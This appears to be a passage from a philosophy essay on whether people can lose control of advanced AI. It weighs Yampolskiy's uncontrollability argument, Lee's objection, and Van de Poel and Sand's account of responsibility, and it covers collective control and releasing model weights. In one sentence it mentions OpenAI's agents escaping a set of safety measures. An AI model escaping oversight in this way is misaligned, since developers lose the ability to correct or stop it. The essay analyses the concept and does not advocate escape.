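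The "disobey me" example proves very little. A soldier can't fully obey that order either, and nobody concludes that sergeants have no control over soldiers. The example shows that some orders are impossible to obey, for a simple machine as much as for an advanced one. Dennett's definition already allows for this, because it covers only the states in a thing's normal range.

A lack of control doesn't follow from unpredictability alone, although that inference is a more serious one. Someone who uses a chess program usually can't predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does. They still control the result, because they can be confident that it will beat their friends and can close it at any time.

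Yampolskiy could answer that a chess program is easy to control because it can only make legal moves. An agent with a bank account and internet access could reach its goal in ways its owner would never accept. The owner doesn't need to predict every action, but does need to know that the agent will avoid whole kinds of action, such as stealing. Uuk and colleagues accept that people might control even a system with the wrong goals if they had good enough safety measures. Whether such measures can keep working as systems become more capable is a factual question. One set of measures failed when OpenAI's agents escaped, but that doesn't show that every set must fail.

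Yampolskiy's conclusion is about *full* control. If nobody can ever have full control of an advanced AI system, then nobody can lose it, so his argument supports Lee's objection. But people can still have partial control and later lose it. Chin and colleagues cite a proposal by Vacek (2023) that we should aim for this kind of limited but considerable control over AI.

#### Control over outcomes

One reply to the objection is that people risk losing control over what happens to them, whether or not they ever controlled the machine. Chin and colleagues' definition of control allows for this, because it is about people's goals rather than the machine.

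Suppose a government has managed its country's grain reserves well enough to feed everyone in 99 years out of 100. Private traders then start using AI systems that buy and sell grain so quickly that the reserves no longer keep prices steady, and the figure falls to 90. The government never controlled the traders' software, but it has lost some control over whether people have enough to eat.

This reply works only where people controlled the outcome before. It works for the grain, because we can compare the government's record before and after. But people have never reliably decided how the next thousand years would go, so the reply doesn't work for the whole future of humanity. Anyone who says that people lost control in such cases has to identify a smaller thing that they did control, such as whether to use a particular technology.

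#### Control that people expected to gain

A different reply is that "loss" can mean failing to get something one had good reason to expect, as in lost profits and lost opportunities. If developers build an AI system expecting to be able to correct it, and find from the first day that they can't, they might say they have lost control.

Van de Poel and Sand's account of responsibility helps explain why this failure matters. They argue that people can reasonably take responsibility for something they don't yet control if they have good grounds to believe they can gain control of it. In their example, someone worried about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood takes responsibility for making it safer, although she has no power over the roads. She might put up warning signs, organise her neighbours or run for the city council.

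If she runs and isn't elected, she has failed to gain control of the traffic, not lost it. The developers likewise never had control of the system, so they didn't lose it. They may still deserve blame for promising to control it without good grounds, and if Yampolskiy is right about systems of this kind, they could never have had good grounds to promise full control.

Whether people lost control or never had it affects what they should do next. People who lost control can look for what changed and try to restore an arrangement that used to work. If they never had control, they have to invent an arrangement or decide not to use the system. Trying to gain control can also create new dangers. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of climate engineering, which might help limit global warming but could introduce risks that nobody can control.

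#### The power not to build or release

Even developers who can't direct an advanced AI system have some control over it at the start, because they can delete it before they first run it. If they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them, and the developers can no longer withdraw the system. They have then lost, on a known date, a power they certainly had. Lee's objection therefore fails for this power, whether or not it holds for full control.

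It is harder to say whether people *together* ever controlled which AI systems would exist. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case by Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a chemical into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake by holding back, because the other two portions would still have poisoned it, so on Fischer and Ravizza's condition none of them controlled whether it was poisoned. Van de Poel and Sand find this conclusion implausible and consider a weaker condition, which requires only that a person's action would make the difference in some possible situation. All three meet it, because each portion would have made the difference if only one of the others had poured.

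Companies that race to build the same AI system are in a similar position if each could stop without preventing the system from being built. Whether they could make and enforce an agreement to stop is a question of fact, and the answer may change over time. If they once could and no longer can, they have lost control together. If they never could, whether they had control depends on whether we use the word for a group whose members could prevent something only by all choosing to hold back.
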